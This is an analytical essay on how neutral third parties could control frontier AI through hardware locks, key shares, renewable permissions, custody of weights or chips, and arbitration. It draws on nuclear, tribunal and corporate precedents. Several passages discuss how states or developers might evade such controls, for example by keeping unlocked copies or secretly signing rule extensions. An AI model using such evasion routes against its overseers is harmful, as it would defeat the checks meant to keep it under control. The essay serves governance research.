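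An approver that can extend the rules alone could use that power to cheat. Suppose three approvers agree on stricter rules, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there can't detect that a newer update exists. Chips could report remotely which version they are running, but a state could claim that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept in a protected processor that numbers every signature, so that the approver couldn't sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

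If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, two of them can refuse together and make demands of the third. Refusing would lock their own chips too, so the threat is most credible from states that need their chips less or can bypass the lock. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, because it could force a reluctant state to share the benefits of AI or accept more safety.

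A majority of two states is both states, so this rule doesn't help an agreement between only the United States and China. They could add a neutral body that signs extensions but not new rules. Any two of the three signatures would keep the current rules in force, while a change would still need both states. Neither state alone could then shut down the other's chips, and the body could not impose rules. The state that wanted stricter rules would lose some bargaining power, though, because it could no longer threaten to let the old ones expire.

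Under *k*-of-*n* voting, a state needs more than *n* − *k* votes to block a rule. If a rule takes seven of ten votes to pass, a state needs four to block it. A state with only three couldn't stop the others from passing a rule that slows down a type of chip only that state uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block, which would in effect make them approvers.

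The stakes of every disagreement are lower if chips can still do a baseline of work after the rules expire. They could run any computation in small clusters, and perhaps any model that the approvers had already accepted as safe, so hospitals would keep their models while frontier research waited. Major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of that research indefinitely, and a state that was behind might withhold its signature to make the leading state share technology. Aarne and Petrie also consider a baseline too difficult for early versions of the hardware.

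Rules that can only be loosened protect chip owners from abusive updates. They might work well after a serious accident, when governments could ban all large computing jobs and then permit the ones they later judged safe. But the approvers could not tighten the rules if researchers found a way to train dangerous models with less compute. They also could not force owners to install a security fix.

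### When a state would cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to work out when two rival states would keep such an agreement. Each state values the agreement at 1. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement, and they race. Three quantities determine whether cheating pays:

- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
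- *P(W|D)* is the probability that the first state to defect (to break the agreement) wins the race, provided that no catastrophe happens.

Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0, so the first state to defect can expect a payoff of *U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)*. The agreement is stable if this is below 1.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race | The agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
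|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie prefer the values in the first row. They chose 1.5 for the value of winning as a compromise. Winning is worth little more than 1 to states that care mostly about keeping what they have, but it might be worth between 2 and 10 to states that value every gain in territory and resources equally. For the 10%, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination, and that an AI-driven war would add to it.

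The second and third rows show how much the threshold depends on the value of winning. Halving the risk of catastrophe lowers the threshold by only four percentage points, but raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers it by about 18. A government whose advisers expect AI to bring permanent military dominance may well put that value above 2.

Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chances if *P(doom)* is above 1 − 1/*U(W)*. The paper misstates this threshold as 1/*U(W)*. If winning is worth 3, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed two-thirds, not one-third.

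The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a great deal. States can only cooperate or defect, although a real government might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to break the chips. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the first row would fall from 74% to 68%, because a failed gamble would be less bad.

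The states also start out equal, which affects whether they join. With the values in the first row, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would join only if the other state offered terms worth at least 8% more to it than an equal agreement.

The stability condition also assumes that each state trusts the other to comply, but a small extension of the model allows for suspicion. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a lone defector wins 70% of the time, which is below the threshold. If both states cheat, they are equally likely to win. A state that complies gets 1 if its rival also complies, but only about 0.41 if its rival cheats. A state that cheats gets about 0.95 if its rival complies and 0.68 if its rival also cheats. It therefore does better to cheat if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival is cheating.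 If inspectors could catch cheating quickly enough to cut a lone defector's chance of winning to 55%, that figure would rise to 79%.

### Why inspection may hold better than locks

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone, with chips that only report violations, would probably be more stable than one with chips that enforce the rules. If an inspector finds that one state is cheating, the other can abandon the limits at once, so the cheating state gains only a small lead. If the chips enforce the limits, a state might secretly find a flaw that unlocks its own chips while its rival's stay locked. The rival would need time to remove the restrictions, and the cheating state could refuse to sign any update that lifted them.

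Verification has the opposite weakness, because the agreement can collapse suddenly. Both states would still have many unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for whatever they had agreed not to do. In the model, the danger of starting a race this way makes cheating less attractive. But real governments misjudge each other, and if the agreement failed, the race that followed might be worse than the one before the agreement.

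Locks would be the better choice if a state could do catastrophic damage, or gain a decisive advantage, before anyone had time to respond. With verification close to real time, the state might have only hours to act. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that a state could do either that quickly.

Under a verification agreement, the third party's inspectors report whether a state has kept to the rules, and each state decides how to respond. This removes the danger that someone will seize or withhold the key, but it doesn't settle a disagreement over what the rules should be.

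### Joint laboratories

States could avoid some disputes over each other's models by building one together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading laboratory from each country and funding it publicly at a level that would keep it ahead of every competitor. They argue that promising to share models wouldn't work, because a state could share an inferior version and keep its best one secret. The joint laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would divide the computing power for running models about equally.

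Separate versions would settle many disagreements over politics and values, but the two states would still have to agree on whether to train the next base model and whether the current one is safe enough to hand over. Goldstein and Salib give no voting rule for those decisions, and two equal partners would deadlock every time they disagreed. Either state could also use what its researchers learned at the joint laboratory in a secret project at home.

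Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, had a rule for such splits, which Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed those votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the 12.5% fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

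The falling threshold broke deadlocks without a neutral party, but it favored whoever wanted to go ahead. That may be reasonable for launching a satellite, but with a risky training run it would be safer to send the dispute to an arbitrator on the sixtieth day and keep the run on hold.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat to develop artificial general intelligence. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members would hold 15% between them. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies that bought shares would get none. Deploying a model or publishing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block a deployment but could not approve one alone.

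The physical controls in the proposal don't match these voting rights. The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and any six of the nine could unlock them, so six allies might unlock a model that the United States had voted to keep locked. Every founding member's leaders would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If one country could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a run that all the others had approved. The switches are meant to guard against an American takeover, but requiring two or three countries to act together would also guard against one, with less risk of blackmail.

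The proposal would not resolve a split between the United States and China either. It invites China to join, but not as a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse. If a laboratory had two equal owners, neither would let the other hold 52%, so they would need an outsider's vote or an arbitrator.

### Chips or money held abroad

A state can also make its promise more believable by depositing something valuable with a third party and agreeing to forfeit the deposit if it breaks its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative ideas is an escrow of money, other assets or chips, though they see three difficulties with it.

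The United States has to get its escrowed property back at some point, and it could wait until then to break its promise. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay in another country indefinitely while American companies used them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the escrow could end a fixed time after AI reached some milestone, which would at least give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

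The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A sum large enough to deter an aggressive government may be more than any government would agree to hand over. And if AI makes the country vastly richer, a sum that is huge today could become trivial. The deposit could grow with the economy, or it could be made up of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

Finally, a country with overwhelming military power might take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so that the attacker would have to strike two targets at once. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

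Somebody must also decide whether the depositor has broken its promise. If the host country both held the chips and made that decision, it could invent a breach to keep them, or ignore a real one under American pressure. It would be safer if a separate tribunal decided and the host only carried out the decision, although a tribunal that took months would be too slow to respond to an attack.

### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

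In 1981, the United States and Iran used an intermediary to agree on terms and a tribunal to decide commercial claims. The United States had frozen Iran's assets after Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. Algeria acted as intermediary and recorded each side's commitments. Iran would release its 52 American hostages, and the United States would return the assets. A new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal would take over Americans' commercial claims against Iran from the US courts.

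Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), a Dutch government publication, sets out the agreement. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three, one of whom becomes president. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses. Most cases go to panels of three, with one member from each group. The neutral member breaks the tie when the other two disagree, but because an award normally needs a majority, has to find terms that at least one of them will accept.

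Americans who won claims against Iran could collect from a security account, so they did not have to rely on Iran's goodwill. As US banks handed over Iranian deposits, half of each transfer went into the account until it held $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. A Dutch depositary kept the money in the name of Algeria's central bank and could not invest it in the United States or Iran. Iran had a strong reason to accept these terms because the United States already held the assets Iran wanted back.

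The account covered only awards against Iran, and the parties complied less reliably with obligations that no deposit secured. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay Iran about $29 million and return some property, including a violin. Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* reports that it is unclear how far the United States has complied. Iran's duty to refill the account also led to a dispute, which the United States took to the tribunal in 1993 in *United States v. Iran, Case A28*.

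A losing party may also try to remove the tie-breaker. Iran challenged the president and another neutral member of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal (notice reprinted by Caplan in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*). Iran could not dismiss them itself because the appointing authority had to decide the challenge. An agreement on AI would need a similar outsider to decide such challenges, chosen before the first dispute.

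The tribunal's pace would be a serious problem for AI. It received about 3,800 claims by its deadline in January 1982, and in early 2026 it was still deliberating on the largest remaining case, which it had heard in 2019. The tribunal has not kept the peace either, and its deposit, which can pay for broken contracts, was never large enough to deter a war. According to *Iran Sues the United States at the Hague Arbitration Court*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA, Iran asked the tribunal in 2026 to rule that American military action had broken the United States' 1981 promise not to intervene in Iran's affairs.

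### The Brcko arbitration

The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 left control of one area, around the town of Brcko, undecided. Bosnia's two new entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska, both wanted it. They were not sovereign states, but they had just fought a war, and neither trusted a Bosnian court to decide. They agreed to binding arbitration, in which each would appoint one arbitrator and those two would choose a third.

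The two arbitrators could not agree on a presiding arbitrator, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed Roberts Owen, an American lawyer, in July 1996. Peace Accords Matrix's *International Arbitration* reports that Republika Srpska then stayed away from the first procedural meeting. Its absence could not stop the case because the parties had already changed the usual voting rule. If there was no majority, the presiding arbitrator's decision would be final, according to the Office of the High Representative (1997), which oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement.

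This gave Owen more freedom than a neutral member of the Iran–United States tribunal has. He did not need either of the other arbitrators to join him, so he could choose a solution that both sides disliked.

In February 1997 the tribunal left the boundary where it was and put off the final decision. It placed the area under an international supervisor because Republika Srpska had not allowed former residents to return or people to move freely. International Crisis Group's *Brcko* explains that the final outcome would depend on how the parties behaved in the meantime. Each therefore had something to lose by defying the supervisor. In 1999 the final award made the area a self-governing district that formally belonged to both parties.

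An arbitrator could use the same method for a disputed AI model, allowing limited use for ninety days and making wider release depend on how the developer's state treated inspectors in that period. But the parties in Brcko complied partly because outsiders had power there. The Security Council backed the 1997 decision the day it was issued (United Nations, 1997), and NATO-led troops were stationed in Bosnia. No foreign force could supervise an American or Chinese data centre in that way. The Iranian security account is a more useful precedent for those two states because it worked without troops. It worked only because the money was already out of Iran's control, so states that want similar security for an AI agreement would have to place chips or money abroad before a dispute arises.

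## Deciding whether the third party needs custody

A neutral body can settle most disputes over a frontier model without holding any part of it, as long as the developer would obey a court. Custody is worth its drawbacks when the developer could do something irreversible, such as publishing the weights, before a judge could act, or when no court has power over the developer or the state behind it, as between the United States and China. Even then, the body rarely needs to hold the whole system, because one key share, or the power to renew a permission, can give it most of the same control.

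### What each kind of control can stop

The table covers the hardest case, in which a developer wants to defy the body's decision. "Legal force" means a court order, a licence or a penalty strong enough to change the developer's mind.

| Power | No custody | Data | Weights or keys | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | Only with legal force | Rarely, because the developer can usually find other data | No for a new model; yes if the run builds on a locked one | Yes, on chips the body controls |
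| Halt a run | Only with legal force | Only if the data never left the custodian | Only if the run needs a key that expires | Yes, but the developer may keep the last checkpoint |
| Block a release | Only with legal force, and perhaps too late | No | Yes, if every copy is locked | Large hosted service: yes. Published weights: no |
| Restrict users | Only with legal force and access to customer records | No | Only if the hardware also checks who is asking | It limits how many people the developer can serve, but not which ones |
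| Withdraw a model | Hosted: only with legal force. Published: no | No | Hosted: yes, if the key expires. Published: no | Hosted: yes. Published: no |
| Order a release to go ahead | Only with legal force | No | Only if the body can unlock a copy and has chips to run it | No |

Custody of compute gives a third party the most control over training because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them. But control over chips does little to stop a developer from publishing weights, because copying a file takes almost no computing power. Only a lock on the weights prevents that, and only if the developer has no unlocked copy.

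No arrangement can recall weights that are already public. The copies are on computers owned by people the third party can't identify, who never agreed to obey it. Holding a decryption key gives it no control over an unencrypted file, and controlling large data centres doesn't stop people from running many open models on small servers. A court can order a known website to take the file down, but it can't order everyone who has downloaded the file to delete it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Any power over publication therefore has to take effect before the developer publishes.

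Custody also does little to help the third party enforce an order to release a model, because an unwilling developer can withhold the staff and safety filters that a service needs. In the running example, though, a decision to allow the release only has to override the partner. The third party doesn't need custody for that unless the partner holds a key share that the developer needs. In that case, the agreement should let the third party supply a substitute share.

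### The case for each design

Custody makes the last step faster. A body that holds a key can stop a model by withholding the key, whereas a court order takes a day or two even in an emergency. But most of the thirty days in the running example are taken up by gathering evidence and arguing about it, and custody doesn't shorten that.

Custody also protects better against open defiance, but large companies seldom openly defy a court, since their directors could be punished for contempt and their customers could leave. A developer is more likely to cheat in secret, by keeping an unlocked copy or renting chips under another name. To guard against secret cheating, both designs depend on inspectors and on employees willing to report what they see.

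Holding nothing is better for the third party's security and liability, because it then has no model to be stolen and no key to lose. Custody is also more expensive, because a custodian needs the same evaluators as any other overseer, plus secure premises, special hardware and regular checks for tampering. Custody is harder to agree on, too. OpenAI signed contracts with four evaluators about two months after Altman promised to admit them, while the chips that would lock a model during training don't exist yet.

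Abuse of power is harder to compare, because custody changes who has to go to court. If an overseer without custody vetoes a safe model, it needs a judge's help to enforce the veto, and the judge may refuse. A custodian's mistaken veto stands until the developer persuades a judge to overturn it. Custody protects the public from a reckless developer, but it makes a corrupt or frightened overseer more dangerous.

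The best argument for custody is that it holds a developer to limits it accepted before it knew how valuable a model would be. That is when a developer is most willing to accept limits, and once the model is worth billions, it may want to break its promise. Iran's security account worked for the same reason. But custody covers only the models and chips the developer handed over. The developer can train its next model somewhere else, and someone still has to check that it handed over every copy of this one.

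The best argument against custody is that the worst known failure of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, came from ignorance. A custodian that knew no more than OpenAI's own staff would have kept approving the tests. This is a strong reason to arrange access before custody. But access is enough only if the company wants to stop once it knows the facts. The 2026 incident offers little evidence about how to handle a developer that understands the danger and carries on anyway.

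### Owning uranium or inspecting it

In early 1946, five consultants to the US State Department faced a similar choice about atomic energy. They began by studying inspection and concluded unanimously that it could not provide security alone if countries remained free to develop atomic energy themselves. Their findings are in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

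Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb, so an inspector would often have had to judge what a country intended. Guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would have taken an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have had to check on people as well as meters and accounts. They would also have needed to know as much as the operators, because inspectors can't search effectively for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The consultants doubted that such capable people would want a job that consisted largely of policing others.

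All these difficulties apply to frontier AI. The same chips and methods produce useful models and dangerous ones, the methods change quickly, and a talented researcher can usually earn more by building models than by checking them. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the controlling agency had to do its own research, which is good advice for an AI overseer whether or not it has custody.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a proposed international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run the dangerous plants, while countries could run civilian reactors under licence. Inspection would still be vital, but it would be simpler because only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium. An inspector who found anyone else enriching it would not have to prove what they meant to do with it.

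The consultants also planned for the arrangement's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would gain a decisive lead if each seized the plants on its soil. Designers of a custodian for AI should likewise ask who would end up with the chips and the keys if the agreement broke down.

The plan depended on uranium being scarce, physical and indispensable. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, and weights are a poor one because, unlike uranium, they can be copied. The plan also depended on its drafters' mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this isn't technically possible. The division between safe work for countries and dangerous work for the authority was therefore partly wrong. A custodian that takes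 only "dangerous" AI models relies on a similar division, and the tests used to draw it are far from perfect.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American version to the United Nations in June 1946, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. No state could veto punishment for a violation. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order and required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended its chances.

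Rival AI developers would face the same problem of who goes first. The first company to deposit its weights or accept a lock on its chips takes a risk that the others haven't taken. Developers could reduce that risk by handing over control on the same day, or by depositing a little at a time and continuing only if the others do.

Baruch put much of his effort into trying to abolish the veto. His critics, including Dean Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war. A voting rule for an AI agreement between great powers would have the same weakness, because what each state could do after the agreement collapsed would matter more than how the states had voted.

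Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better negotiating would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have seemed threatening to the Soviet Union. That problem affects inspection as well as ownership, so dropping custody would not have produced an agreement in 1946.

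The UN's atomic energy commission was gone by 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Partial enforcement has a mixed record. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and the agency had no power to stop the countries building them. Since China's first test in 1964, however, only five more countries are thought to have built such weapons. Inspection probably helped, along with alliances and threats. But it also failed in Iraq, much as the consultants had predicted. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium while the agency was regularly checking its declared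 sites.

This history is evidence that inspection is easier to agree on than international ownership, but not that it is more effective, because nobody ever tried ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this history is also a single case, and they list several ways AI differs: private companies lead its development, more people can enter the field, and outsiders find it harder to verify what anyone is doing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from Baruch's failure, though some have revived the idea of international control.

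### Taking over a company or adding a vote

Delaware company law has a strong and a weak remedy for deadlock. The weak one is a provisional director, under section 353 of the Delaware Code's *Close Corporations; Special Provisions*. A judge can appoint one when a board is too divided to run the business to the stockholders' general advantage. The provisional director must be impartial, can't be a stockholder or creditor, and gets one vote like any other director. Only close corporations can have one. These are companies that have chosen that status, have at most 30 stockholders and don't sell their shares to the public.

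Section 226's strong remedy is a court-appointed custodian, who can take over the company's affairs. If the directors are deadlocked, the court can appoint one only when the deadlock threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders can't end it. The custodian keeps the business going and doesn't liquidate it unless the court orders otherwise (FindLaw, *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock*). The court can also try a provisional director first and appoint a custodian later.

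A deadlock between its two founders hurt TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe were its only directors, and each effectively controlled half the shares. According to the Delaware Supreme Court in *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), they fought over hiring, pay, acquisitions and office leases, and Shawe secretly read Elting's emails. The company stayed profitable, but staff left and major clients grew worried.

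In May 2014 Elting asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint a custodian and sell the company. That December the court refused to appoint an interim custodian, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery refuses to appoint temporary custodian for deadlocked company* (2014). It held a six-day trial and appointed a custodian to mediate, but the founders still couldn't settle. The judge then considered leaving them alone, adding a tie-breaker to the board, or selling the company. He rejected the tie-breaker because the founders were young, and an outsider and the court might have had to settle their quarrels for decades. He chose a sale in August 2015, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in February 2017. Shawe bought out Elting the following year.

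The judge's objection to a tie-breaker is weak for a dispute over one release, because the outsider's job ends with the decision. It is stronger for a standing body that votes on every large training run, particularly if the developer and the partner disagree about nearly all of them. But the remedy he chose has no equivalent in AI safety, because a government can't sell its citizens' interest in not being harmed the way Elting could take money for her half of the company and leave.

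A Delaware custodian controls a company because a judge has given him authority and because employees, banks and buyers respect the judge's order. Despite his title, he doesn't need custody in the physical sense used for AI. The case is evidence that strong legal authority can work without physical control, at least where courts are powerful and the assets can't disappear quickly.

It also shows that a court starting from nothing is too slow for a dispute with a thirty-day limit, so the parties need to name a tie-breaker in advance. The decision to sell came fifteen months after Elting's petition, and the appeal ended almost three years after it. The court can move much faster. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Bighorn Ventures Nevada, LLC v. Solis et al* (2022), a judge ruled on an emergency request for a custodian the day after the parties submitted it. But she refused the request, which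 is easier than taking over a company on a day's notice.

Neither remedy would help the government partner directly, because only stockholders can ask for a custodian, and usually only directors or stockholders can ask for a provisional director. To justify a custodian in a divided company, the applicant must also show danger to the business rather than to the public. Anthropic's trust owns a share, so it could presumably apply if the board deadlocked, but it would have to show that the deadlock was hurting Anthropic.

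### A mediator who cannot enforce anything

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) prove in *Mediation and Peace* that, in their model, a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as many conflicts as an arbitrator who can enforce her decisions.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100 points. If they fight, the total shrinks to 70. Each side has an even chance of being strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong side gets all 70 against a weak one, while two equally matched sides get 35 each. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength can expect 52.5 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split of 50 each.

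The best an arbitrator can do is ask each side privately how strong it is and then follow fixed rules. Two weak sides get 50 each. A strong side facing a weak one gets 62.5. If both say they are strong, half the time she gives them 50 each, and half the time she walks away and lets them fight. The risk of a fight deters weak sides from pretending to be strong. The overall chance of a fight is 12.5%.

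A mediator can't make a strong side accept 62.5, because that offer would reveal that its opponent is weak, and the strong side could then get 70 by fighting. So when one side is strong and the other weak, she proposes 70 for the strong side 62.5% of the time and an equal split the rest of the time. A strong side offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Fighting is worth exactly 50 to it on average, so it has no reason to refuse. Its average share against a weak opponent is still 62.5, and the chance of a fight is again 12.5%. If the two sides announced their strength directly and honestly, the chance of a fight would be at least 20%.

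The result depends on confidentiality, since the mediator has to keep a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak. In the running example, strength might mean how well each side would do in court, or how long the developer could wait. A mediator can reasonably keep those things secret, but the dispute is mainly about test results, which she should not hide from anyone who has to judge whether the model is safe.

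Some of the model's other assumptions fit even less well. Its mediator has no information of her own, whereas a good neutral body runs its own tests. She must also be able to commit to walking away. Hörner and colleagues find that without this commitment, mediation may do no better than direct talks. Walking away hurts both sides in their model, but in the running example it triggers the default, which gives one side what it wanted.

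The model also counts every settlement as a success, even one that harms people who weren't party to the talks. If the developer and the partner agreed to release an AI system that later helped someone black out a city, the mediator would still have succeeded by this standard.

Finally, the arbitrator in the comparison is weaker than a custodian. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) notes that she can enforce her decision but can't force the parties into arbitration. A body that already holds a key can block the model even if the developer refuses to take part.

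Casella and colleagues also tested the theory in a laboratory, with a computer as the mediator. People were more honest with the computer than with each other, as the theory predicts, but they reached peaceful settlements no more often. One reason is that a little lying can undo the best outcome. In the example above, if one weak side in ten falsely claimed to be strong, a strong side offered 50 would expect slightly more than 50 from fighting. If strong sides therefore refused every equal split, the chance of a fight would rise from 12.5% to 47%. Participants refused less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation.

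The model in *Mediation and Peace* suits rival states better than a developer and its government partner. A race can leave both states worse off, each hides how capable its AI is, and nobody can enforce a decision against either. A trusted mediator who meets them separately might achieve a lot. But the paper is only weak evidence that enforcement is unnecessary in a dispute about whether a particular AI model is dangerous.

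### Holding one share, or the power to renew

In a design between the two, the developer keeps the weights and the chips. The neutral body holds something the model can't run without but which is useless by itself, such as one share of a key or the power to renew a permission that otherwise expires. The body can refuse, but it can't run, copy or publish the model, and neither could a thief who broke into its offices.

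Unlike a reactor, which a supplier can eventually stop by sending no more fuel, a model can run indefinitely on the same weights. If the developer must regularly renew its permission to run the model, the third party can withdraw the model by refusing renewal, without sending anyone to switch it off.

Shorter permissions let the body stop a model sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely. If permission lasts 30 days and the danger appears at a random moment, the model runs for another 15 days on average after the body decides to stop it. With weekly renewal, the average falls to three and a half days. But if each renewal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing by accident, the yearly chance of an unintended shutdown rises from 1.2% with twelve renewals to 5.1% with 52. Weekly renewal with a short grace period is probably better for a new model, and monthly renewal for one that hospitals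 depend on. In an emergency, a court order could stop the model before its permission expires.

The body can still stop a developer's product under this arrangement, so developers may object that it amounts to custody. But they keep their secrets, and a dishonest body can do less with what it holds than a dishonest custodian could. The body could still demand favours in return for its signature, so the agreement should let a judge or an arbitrator order a renewal.

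The technology is a more serious limitation. With the hardware available in late 2026, a neutral body could at most control the keys for protected machines that serve customers. It would still need a contract, inspections and a penalty to deal with any unlocked copy the developer had retained from training, so the middle course can only supplement legal force.

### The three designs on the thirtieth day

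Suppose the neutral body in the running example forbids the release. The table compares an overseer that relies on a contract and the courts, a full custodian that keeps the only usable copy of the weights and lets the developer use it under supervision, and a body that holds one necessary key share and must renew permission every week.

| What happens next | Overseer without custody | Full custodian | Key share with weekly renewal |
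|---|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts the veto | No release | No release | No release |
| The developer tries to launch a hosted service | The service runs until a court stops it, probably for a few days | The service can't start | The service can't start on locked machines |
| The developer tries to publish the weights | It succeeds unless a court acts first | It fails, unless it kept a copy | It fails, unless it has an unlocked copy |
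| The body had missed its deadline instead | The default in the contract applies | The model waits, even if the default is release, until someone makes the custodian act | The model waits, unless someone else can supply the share |
| Thieves take everything the body holds | They get test results | They may get the model | They get test results and one useless share |
| The body allows the release, then changes its mind | It goes back to court | It switches the model off | It lets the permission expire within a week |

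The veto works equally well under all three designs if the developer accepts it. If the developer launches a hosted service despite the veto, an overseer without custody loses a few days in stopping it. That delay could be serious, but the developer can see what its customers ask and can cut off anyone who seems to be planning an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, a one-day delay is as bad as a one-year delay because the copies can't be recalled.

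Before choosing a design, the parties should find out whether the developer might ever publish the model's weights. If the developer will only host the model, a contract is probably enough, as long as it allows an emergency injunction and requires the developer to give notice before publishing weights. If the developer may publish, or if the partner doesn't trust it to give notice, a key share is worth having, and the parties have to arrange it before training begins. Full custody would add little protection against publication beyond what a key share provides, because both fail if the developer has kept an unlocked copy. It would also create a second place from which someone could steal the model.

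## Running a dispute and testing the stop

Whichever kind of control the parties choose, they also have to agree in advance how the neutral body will decide. The steps suggested here are proposals, not existing rules. Some come from Rosenbacke and colleagues, and others from an analysis that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published after the US government forced one of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

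### Referral, freeze and evidence

The developer and the government partner should both be able to refer a dispute. But if no one else can, nobody will bring a case when both want the release, even if an evaluator has found a serious problem. If anyone can, a rival could use referrals to delay a competitor. Evaluators and employees could therefore refer a dispute confidentially, but nothing would be paused until the neutral body accepts the case. Rivals and customers could send evidence but not start a case.

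A referral by either party should freeze the disputed action, which in the running example is the release. A wider freeze on all work with the model would protect against dangers inside the company, but it would also stop engineers from fixing the problem. Freezing a model that is already on sale would take it away from its users, so it should stay available unless somebody uses an emergency stop, though the developer should not publish its weights or delete any logs while the case is open. To discourage referrals made only to cause delay, the freeze could end if the objector hasn't filed its evidence within three days.

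The partner would file the transcripts of its power-grid test, state the number of attempts, and identify the version it tested. The developer would file its evidence on safeguards and identify the exact version it plans to release. Both should say whether models already on the market can do the same thing, because blocking one model achieves little if many others can too.

Each side will want to see what the other has filed. If the developer can't see the partner's transcripts, it can't show that the partner made a mistake, but sharing them could reveal weaknesses in the grid. At a minimum, the neutral body should either give the developer enough detail to reproduce the result or itself reproduce the result in front of both sides.

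### The burden of proof

The developer knows the model best, which is a reason to make the developer prove that the model is safe. But nobody can prove that a model has no exploitable weakness, so a developer with the whole burden of proof might never win. If the partner has the whole burden, a danger that nobody has had time to study doesn't count. A reasonable compromise is for the partner to show a specific, credible danger, and then for the developer to show that its safeguards reduce that danger to an agreed level.

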